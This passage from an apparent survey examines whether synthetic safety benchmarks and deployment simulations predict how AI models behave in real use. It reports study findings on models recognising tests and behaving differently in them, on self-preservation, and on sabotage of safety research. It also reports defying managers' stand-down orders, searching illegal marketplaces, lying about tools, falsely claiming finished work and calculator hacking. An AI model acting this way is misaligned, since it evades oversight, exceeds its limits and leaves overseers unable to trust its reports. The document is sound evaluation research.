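The synthetic splits predicted rankings on human-written questions only slightly better than guessing, which would put half the pairs of models in the same order. Of the 153 pairs of splits, ten had a concurrence above 0.7. Concurrence wasn't much higher between splits of the same kind. When each dataset held out longer examples, it averaged 0.16.

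But eight of the ten synthetic splits came from SCAN. COGS, which is also synthetic, had the highest average concurrence with the other datasets, at 0.36. Both human-written datasets require models to write database queries, so some of their agreement may come from the shared task. The results show that a synthetic benchmark can rank models very differently from a natural one, and the contrast between SCAN and COGS suggests that resemblance to the real task matters at least as much as whether a person wrote the text.

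The six approaches were two LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network), a Transformer trained from scratch, two pretrained Transformers called T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, a system designed to combine parts. Sun and colleagues trained or fine-tuned each one separately on every dataset. Scores could differ greatly even between the two pretrained models. On the SCAN split that withholds combinations with "jump" from training, T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%. The gap was smaller on one split of GeoQuery, where T5 scored 91.0% and BART 77.1%.

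Today's assistants have more similar designs, and users usually give them instructions instead of fine-tuning them for each task. Benchmarks might therefore rank them more consistently, according to general ability. But they were also trained on far more text, which could make the rankings less consistent. When Sun and colleagues replaced some words with invented ones, the pretrained models did much worse, while the models trained from scratch did not. Rankings of current models could therefore depend partly on whether a benchmark's vocabulary, or even the benchmark itself, appeared in their pretraining data. The 2023 concurrence figures shouldn't be applied to these models.

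### A general alignment factor

A more recent safety benchmark suggests much greater consistency. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In one scenario, a user asks for help pitching a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer, and claims more and more experience when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on a set of 50 conversations.

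Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, with an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviours. Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the 37 scores that varies most between models. That combination accounted for 60.2% of the variation. If the scores were unrelated, it would rarely account for more than about 14% with the same number of models. They call the combination a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

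Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours that correlated negatively with the general factor (−0.113). The scoring gives high marks for good conduct, such as supporting a switch that can turn the model off, so the negative sign would mean that generally better models did slightly worse on self-preservation. Petrova and Burden suggest the opposite, that models with better general scores show less self-preserving behaviour. The correlation is too close to zero to support either reading. The general factor explains about 1% of the variation in self-preservation, so a company that picked the model with the best overall score would learn almost nothing about how it responds to being shut down.

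Several things could produce a general factor. Models may have a broad disposition to behave well or badly. Developers may also train for all these behaviours at once, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge, so that models from a company with a large safety team score well on all of them. Some of the behaviours are closely related, such as "deception" and "strategic deception", whose scores had a correlation of 0.93. One judge also scored every conversation, so any bias it had could affect all the scores. Comparisons with judges from two other companies showed no sign that it favoured Claude models, but all three might give higher scores to the same style of answer.

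### Agreement between artificial tests

Even a real general factor across benchmarks would not show that the scores predict safety in deployment. Two synthetic benchmarks can rank models alike because both measure how models respond to generated conversations, which may look unusually tidy or obviously like tests.

Two benchmarks that share artificial features can agree closely with each other and still predict deployment poorly. Let *T* be a model's tendency to misbehave and *S* its response to the shared features. Each benchmark measures *T* + *S* plus its own noise, while behavior in deployment reflects *T* plus noise. Suppose all these quantities are independent, *T* and each noise term have a variance of 1, and *S* has a variance of 4. The correlation between the benchmarks is then 5/6, or 0.83, while the correlation of either one with deployment is 1/√12, or 0.29. Adding a third benchmark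 from the same generator would not expose the problem, because its scores would also include *S* and so agree with the first two.

Only data from outside the shared process can expose it. Petrova and Burden's human raters rated the scenarios fairly realistic, averaging 4.1 out of 5, but people can find a conversation plausible without knowing how a model will treat it. Petrova and Burden leave the comparison with incident reports and user complaints to future work.

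### Capability as a common cause

A synthetic benchmark can also rank models similarly to a natural one because more capable models do better on both. A more capable model may understand an error message that confuses a weaker one, and so report more failures correctly without being more honest.

Petrova and Burden compared their general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. For the 19 models with both scores, the correlation was 0.72, so capability could account for about 52% of the variation. The rest has other causes, including measurement error. Mistral Large 3, for instance, had the lowest score of all, below the same company's Medium and Small models. The overlap also depends on the benchmark. MASK, a test of honesty, did not track capability, but Petrova and Burden cite earlier work by Ren and colleagues which found that many safety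 benchmarks track it closely. This lets developers present ordinary progress as progress in safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

Partial correlation is the standard way to remove a common cause. If *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between two benchmarks, and *r*<sub>1c</sub> and *r*<sub>2c</sub> are their correlations with capability, the adjusted correlation is

(*r*<sub>12</sub> − *r*<sub>1c</sub>*r*<sub>2c</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>1c</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>2c</sub>²)).

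Suppose a synthetic and a natural benchmark have a correlation of 0.60, and each has a correlation of 0.72 with capability. Adjusting for capability lowers the correlation between the benchmarks to (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.17, so nearly all the apparent agreement came from capability. Predicting each benchmark's scores from capability with a straight line and correlating the errors gives the same answer, so the adjustment applies the idea behind effective robustness to both benchmarks at once.

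If the capability index used for the adjustment measures only mathematics and coding, it may miss the skill needed to read a tool's output, and the adjusted scores will still partly reflect capability. Researchers can also compare models of similar capability, or two copies of one model that differ only in their safety training. The second design has fewer confounders, but it tests whether benchmarks show similar effects from that training, not whether they rank unrelated models alike.

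Whether to adjust a ranking for capability depends on the decision. A company buying an assistant wants the one that gives the fewest false confirmations, and its customers don't care whether the reason is honesty or skill, so the unadjusted ranking is the relevant one. A developer who claims that a new training method made its model more honest has to show a larger improvement than greater capability alone would have brought.

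## Models that recognise synthetic tests

As models become more capable, they also get better at recognising tests, and may notice that a benchmark conversation is synthetic. The customer service company intends to vary only whether a tool call succeeds, but its failed bookings also involve tidy customers, invented hotels and model-written error messages. If noticing these details changes how the assistant behaves, the benchmark partly measures its response to them.

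Models' ability to recognise tests already affects safety assessments. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Recognising, saying and acting

"Evaluation awareness" can mean that a model distinguishes tests from real use when asked, that its output mentions being tested without prompting, or that it behaves differently in tests than in real use. Researchers measure each separately.

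Researchers measure this ability by showing a model transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which are which. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ask the model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its output would go to a user or an evaluator. The share of answers that point to a test is the transcript's score, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate tests from real use. The questions may make a model suspicious, but if they raise every score equally, the AUROC doesn't change because the transcripts stay in the same order. The result is roughly an upper bound on what the model notices in practice, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

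Researchers measure the share of transcripts in which a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. A second language model usually searches the replies and any written reasoning for such remarks. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A remark also doesn't prove that the model believes it is in a test, since models often raise the possibility and then carry on as if the situation were real.

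To measure a change in behaviour, researchers make the same request in two contexts, one more test-like than the other. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, call the difference the safety validity gap,

SVG = |*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>|,

where *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are the rates of some behaviour, such as refusal, in the two contexts. If an assistant gives false confirmations in 10% of ordinary conversations and in 6% when told that a grader will assess it, the gap is four points. This measure bears most directly on whether a benchmark predicts deployment. But it shows only the effect of the cue that the researchers added, and a real test may differ from real use in many other ways.

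### How well models can tell

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) was an early study of how well models recognise tests. It tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts, and scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

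These scores partly depend on factors other than whether a conversation is a test or real use. Every model in the *EvalDetectBench* comparison was more likely to classify a conversation as real if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's side. The writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, though it should have explained none.

A prompt's format also affects how well models recognise tests. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on 500 of the chat transcripts from the 2025 study. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. The researchers then used 5,733 prompts in which test questions and real requests each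 appeared both in benchmark format and in casual wording. On these prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. A nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, because it classified almost everything in benchmark format as a test.

An assistant that becomes more careful whenever it sees a benchmark's format will distort the benchmark's results, even if it doesn't understand that it is being tested. A company therefore can't dismiss the change in behaviour as an artefact.

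### Whether the three go together

Nayan and colleagues ran two experiments on behaviour. One tested a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented a task as real or as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% under the real framing to 10.7% under the hypothetical one. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%) and ambiguous replies made up most of the difference, so the hypothetical framing made this model less firm but not clearly more harmful.

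The other experiment gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the reply. Both framings lowered average compliance, and their results differed by only one point. Some models changed much more. A hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B.

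Nayan and colleagues argue that a model's ability to detect tests, the effect on its behaviour and the ease of manipulating either one vary independently, so no single awareness score can predict safety in deployment. They compared six measures across the models and found only one significant correlation out of 15. This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because with about 35 models a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant, and the comparison could have missed several modest relationships. The one significant correlation (−0.79) also counts against independence, since it links detection to behaviour. The models that recognised tests best were the least affected by the framing of harmful requests, even after adjusting for size. A high detection score is therefore a poor reason to expect a large change in behaviour, at least among small open models.

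Whether a model's replies show unprompted awareness of being tested seems largely separate from whether its internal activations distinguish tests from real use. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on six open models to distinguish test prompts from real ones, and all six probes had an AUROC above 0.7 at their best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and the awareness expressed in the reply was always below 0.19. A low correlation is partly inevitable when so few replies express awareness, but the result does show that the absence of such signs is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

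### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which examines what features of a test let models recognise it. The study tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. It used Petri, software from Anthropic in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the output of every tool the tested model uses. The tested model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. In some scenarios, it had to help make another model, or itself, less inclined towards self-preservation.

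A model can become suspicious because of the task, such as a request to weaken its own instinct for survival, or because of the environment, such as a tool whose output looks fake. Only cues in the environment can make test results a less reliable guide to deployment, because fake tool output occurs only in the test. If someone makes a suspicious request from the test in real use, it will look just as suspicious there, and the model should behave as it did in the test.

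Suppose a model sabotages 4% of tasks when it does not suspect a test and none when it does. If the task alone makes it suspect a test 30% of the time, the sabotage rate is 0.7 × 4% = 2.8%, both in the test and in deployment. If fake tool outputs in the test raise the rate of suspicion there to 80%, the measured sabotage rate falls to 0.2 × 4% = 0.8%, while the deployment rate is still 2.8%.

This argument holds only if the test contains the same tasks as deployment. If a benchmark contains more extreme tasks than real traffic does, its overall rate will be wrong, as it would be with any unrepresentative mix of cases. Sensitive tasks may also arouse less suspicion as companies give them to models more often.

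To separate the two kinds of cue, Souly and colleagues collected records of their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They had a language model summarise the task in each record, then ran those tasks again in an environment that simulated Claude Code's instructions and tools. The real and simulated versions in each pair had the same task, so a model could tell them apart only by the environment. When asked to pick the test, the best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing.

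The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, even in the improved environment. The models often pointed to the task's high stakes and sensitive subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test unprompted in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

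*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which used scenarios similar to Anthropic's honeypots, also concludes that recognition depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is. If that holds generally, inferring deployment behaviour from synthetic tests is safer than raw detection rates suggest. But AISI's real records all came from its own staff and involved one model, so the near-parity there may not extend to other users. Newer models have also done better at the same comparison.

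### Making a test harder to recognise

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, published two methods in September 2026. One, critique refinement, uses the model under test to improve each thing the auditor writes:

1. The auditor drafts its next move, such as a user message or a tool's output.
2. A copy of the model under test reads the conversation and explains what makes the draft look artificial.
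3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like real use.
5. The auditor revises the winner once more in the same way.
6. Four drafts go through this process in parallel, and a knockout tournament selects one of them.
7. The conversation continues with the winning draft, and the auditor keeps no record of the others.

The other method changes the environment. A coding assistant normally runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Petri's auditor has to invent one. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead run the model inside a real harness, such as Claude Code, and intercept the messages between the harness and the model. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool outputs, but the instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders come from the harness.

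Researchers measure realism by showing the model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. The realism win rate is how often the model picks the test transcript. At 50%, the model would be unable to tell them apart.

| Model under test | Standard audit | Critique refinement | Standard coding audit | Coding audit in a real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
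| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the methods worked best for every model in the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5, for instance, reached only 9%. The harness results come from 12 scenarios and 12 rewordings of them, and only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

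Most of the real transcripts involved ordinary tasks, so these win rates reflect cues in both the task and the environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore followed AISI in re-creating 50 real coding tasks. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, but neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, which could still recognise the simulated environment at least four times in five. AISI's finding of near-parity did not hold for newer models and different records.

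Critique refinement nearly eliminated unprompted remarks about tests. Claude Opus 4.7's average score for such remarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 with the harness alone to 0.01 when critique refinement was added. A developer who monitored only what models say would conclude that they had stopped recognising tests.

A more realistic test may also stop testing what its designer wanted, because an attempt to provoke misbehaviour is unrealistic. For GPT-5.5, a judge's score for how closely the audit followed its original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Realism still improved in scenarios where this score held up. Letting a model edit its own test also makes collusion possible, though the researchers saw no sign of it.

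### Whether recognition makes scores too good or too bad

Many researchers worry that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. In an Alignment Forum post, Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. But a blatantly harmful request can make a model both suspect a test and refuse, so a correlation between suspicion and refusal doesn't show that one causes the other.

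Some researchers have therefore edited the models' written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing remarks about a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found such remarks have little effect on behaviour. These results are compatible if the effect varies between behaviours, or if a model can act on a suspicion that it is being tested without writing it down.

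Another approach is to change the model's internal activations. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most when a model mentioned a test, and held them at the values they usually take on other text. Remarks about tests became rare, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of these remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, and about half of the fall disappeared when the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the model had refused because it recognised the test. An evaluator who suppresses awareness in this way may weaken refusal itself and overestimate how badly the model would behave in deployment.

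Recognising a test can also make a model less safe. When Nayan and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B towards "evaluation", harmful requests succeeded 7.5 points more often, and pushing them towards "deployment" lowered the success rate by the same amount. The effect may depend partly on what the model infers the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. A model may comply with a harmful request because it infers that it is in a test that rewards following instructions.

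This supports the opposing view that tests make models look worse than they are, because a model may misbehave if it believes nothing is real. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite further evidence from Gram, a system for auditing Gemini agents. More realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. But because both changed, the result doesn't show how much of the sabotage came from disbelief rather than the nudges.

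In their own audits, some misbehaviour counts rose and others fell. The table shows how many of each model's nearly 150 transcripts scored at least 5 out of 10 for a given type of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Model | Standard audits | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking drastic initiatives nobody asked for | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 5 |
| Going along with harmful requests that look legitimate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 19 |
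| Misreporting its work in long tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 14 |

In one standard audit, GPT-5.5 ran monitoring software at a power station and twice alerted the regulator, the second time after managers had told it to stand down. The realistic version had no such order and no imminent false report, and GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel. Sonnet 4.6 refused a blunt request for drugs in a standard audit, but in the realistic version it searched an illegal marketplace for a polite customer before stopping itself. Both comparisons changed the situation as well as its realism, so they don't isolate the effect of recognising a test. The researchers also chose these categories after reading the transcripts where scores had moved most, which probably exaggerates the differences.

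For refusals, the evidence suggests that recognising tests makes some larger reasoning models look safer than they are, though by less than the experiments on activations first suggest. Results for smaller models are mixed. Crude tests of drastic action and sabotage probably make models look less safe than they are, because the tests apply pressure that real users seldom would. When the failure is going along with a plausible request, crude tests seem to make models look safer than they are, because a blunt version of the request is easier to refuse.

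No study here measured false booking confirmations, but Opus 4.8 misreported its actions in a similar way. In one realistic audit, it told a director that it had sent a compliance notice to two people, although it had no email tool. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute such failures to long tasks with many tools, which gave the model more opportunities to misreport. Short test conversations with a single tool could therefore understate the company's problem, even if its assistant did not recognise them as tests.

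## Forecasts checked against production traffic

A company can check whether its tests predict false confirmations by writing down a forecast before release and counting the false confirmations afterwards. OpenAI published a check of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT and then measured how often it did. The forecasts were based on recorded conversations, so the results are only indirect evidence about synthetic benchmarks, but they show how accurate a forecast can be when the test cases closely resemble deployment.

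### How deployment simulation works

In a deployment simulation, an unreleased model answers messages that real users sent to an older model. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
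4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for everything on it, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The simulation covers one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

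Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They left out business accounts, outside developers' traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply to ordinary chat.

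The study tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine include "lying about tools", which would cover false booking confirmations. GPT-5 Thinking graded the simulated and real replies with the same instructions, so the study measures how well the simulation predicts the grader's labels. If the grader can't detect a failure, it will be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the forecast will still look accurate.

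### The forecasts and their rivals

The main error measure is the larger rate divided by the smaller one:

error = max(r<sub>forecast</sub>/r<sub>real</sub>, r<sub>real</sub>/r<sub>forecast</sub>).

If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. To avoid dividing by zero, Williams and colleagues estimate each rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of failures in *N* replies.

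They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The previous-rate baseline assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The other baseline, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already reports scores on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. To turn a score *x* into a forecast rate *q*, the researchers fitted

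log *q* = α log *x* + β

separately for each of nine categories of disallowed content. Each line has two unknowns and only three earlier models to fit.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the new forecasts were still made without knowledge of the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

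### Direction of change

In the nine categories that both methods could predict, the real rate changed 27 times across the three successive releases. Thirteen of these changes were at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes of this size.

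Three of the baseline's six misses were ties, in which it predicted no change because no model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts. Excluding the ties, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the baseline in seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the baseline was right nine times and the simulation eight.

A developer can't use the 92% figure directly, because it learns which rates changed by 1.5-fold only after release. Beforehand, it can see only which changes the simulation predicts will be that large. The published comparison had 12 such predictions, and ten got the direction right. That is still a good record, but only four of the 12, all correct about direction, were for GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts.

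### Forecasts of the rate

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last column gives the error from assuming that the rate did not change from GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast error | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
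| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
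| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive. The real rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted it to within 5%. The worst forecast is for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000, and the real rate was 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

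The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. A correlation this high is possible even when every forecast is wrong by about a factor of three. Suppose four behaviours occur 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times in 100,000 replies, and the forecasts are 3, 3.3, 300 and 333. The correlation of the logarithms is still 0.90, because the differences between the behaviours are much larger than the errors.

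In real traffic, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. GPT-5.2 had a similar pattern, so its rates would have predicted most of the variation between categories. The correlation with GPT-5.4's published real rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation's high correlation therefore shows that it gets the order of magnitude right for most categories, but not that it forecasts better than GPT-5.2's rates do.

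### Whether the simulation beat "nothing changes"

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues used a score that penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed count. If a category has *K* failures in *N* replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the average penalty per reply is

−(1/*N*)[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)].

The simulation had a lower penalty than the previous-rate baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The test gave no evidence that simulation is better overall (*p* = 0.66).

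A few categories determined this result. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference. The team had mistakenly registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. Before the correction, the simulation had the lower average penalty, but even then the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20).

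The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A noisy but informative forecast would be expected to show this pattern, since assuming no change produces little error when the rate changes little. A developer might reasonably keep the previous rate as its default forecast and investigate wherever the simulation predicts a large departure from it.

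The simulation had a lower penalty than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the baseline's prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and from that score the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 in 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. The baseline's failure here is relevant to any benchmark that models can pass perfectly.

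### Where the errors came from

A simulation can fail because the new model's environment is unrealistic, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. They measured the environment error by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rates on these prefixes with its real rates. They measured the prefix error by comparing its simulated rates on its own prefixes with those on GPT-5.2's prefixes.

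For example, GPT-5.4 might misbehave 30 times per 100,000 replies in real traffic, 10 times when simulated on its own prefixes, and 15 times when simulated on GPT-5.2's prefixes. The environment error is then a factor of 3 (30/10), and the prefix error is a factor of 1.5 (15/10). These errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is too low by only a factor of 2.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. If so, the earlier conversations themselves predicted the next model's fairly well, at least over a few months.

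Traffic changes over time, and in most categories misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Using only the most recent conversations may therefore reduce the prefix error. However, OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

### Simulating tools

The customer service company would have trouble with tool calls at step 2. Suppose a customer in an old conversation asked for a flight, and the new assistant called the booking tool. The company would not want to buy a ticket, but if it reused the old tool output, that output might not match the new call.

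Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. A second language model invented each tool's response. To make the responses realistic, they gave it four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, with the tool outputs that really occurred
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
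- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same conversation and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still tell the continuations apart. GPT-5.4 also powered the simulator, so it may have failed to recognize its own mistakes.

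A more direct check compares simulated rates of misbehaviour with known ones. When GPT-5.4 continued its own old Codex conversations, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The researchers also simulated GPT-5.5 and forecast more misbehaviour in most categories, but they did not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The study therefore does not yet show that simulation can predict a new model's behaviour as an agent.

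### How recognisable the test cases were

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit scheming. Their format often revealed that they were tests, such as when a task required a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

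A similar contrast appeared in the model's written reasoning, which mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

These results don't explain why Challenging Prompts made worse forecasts, because those prompts also came from real conversations, and OpenAI says tests built from such data don't have this problem. A more likely cause is that the prompts were chosen because older models failed on them, which makes them a poor sample of what users ask.

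Unexpected tool results, such as a failed booking, may also make a model in real use suspect that it is being tested. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models mention being tested, in both real and simulated conversations, when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it.

### A public substitute for private traffic

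To test whether the method works without private logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is slightly better than chance.

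Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65. When they ranked the models within each category, to remove the differences between common and rare behaviours, the average rank correlation was 0.57. Testing on WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the production rate, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations took place.

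Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages. An outside auditor could use WildChat to study harassment or bad medical advice in chat, but it would be of little use for predicting false booking confirmations.

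Sheahan and Carroll also made the closest comparison with a fully synthetic test. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a judge flagged any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing software. The two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

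The two sets of scores may agree because ordinary prompts and invented high-stakes scenarios both measure a broad tendency to behave well. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults such as hallucination and poor refusals. General progress between older and newer models could produce much of the agreement, since both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names from release dates on a graph. The result is encouraging for rankings across companies, but both tests are pre-release, and nobody has checked Petri's scores against production rates in this way.

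### Later forecasts

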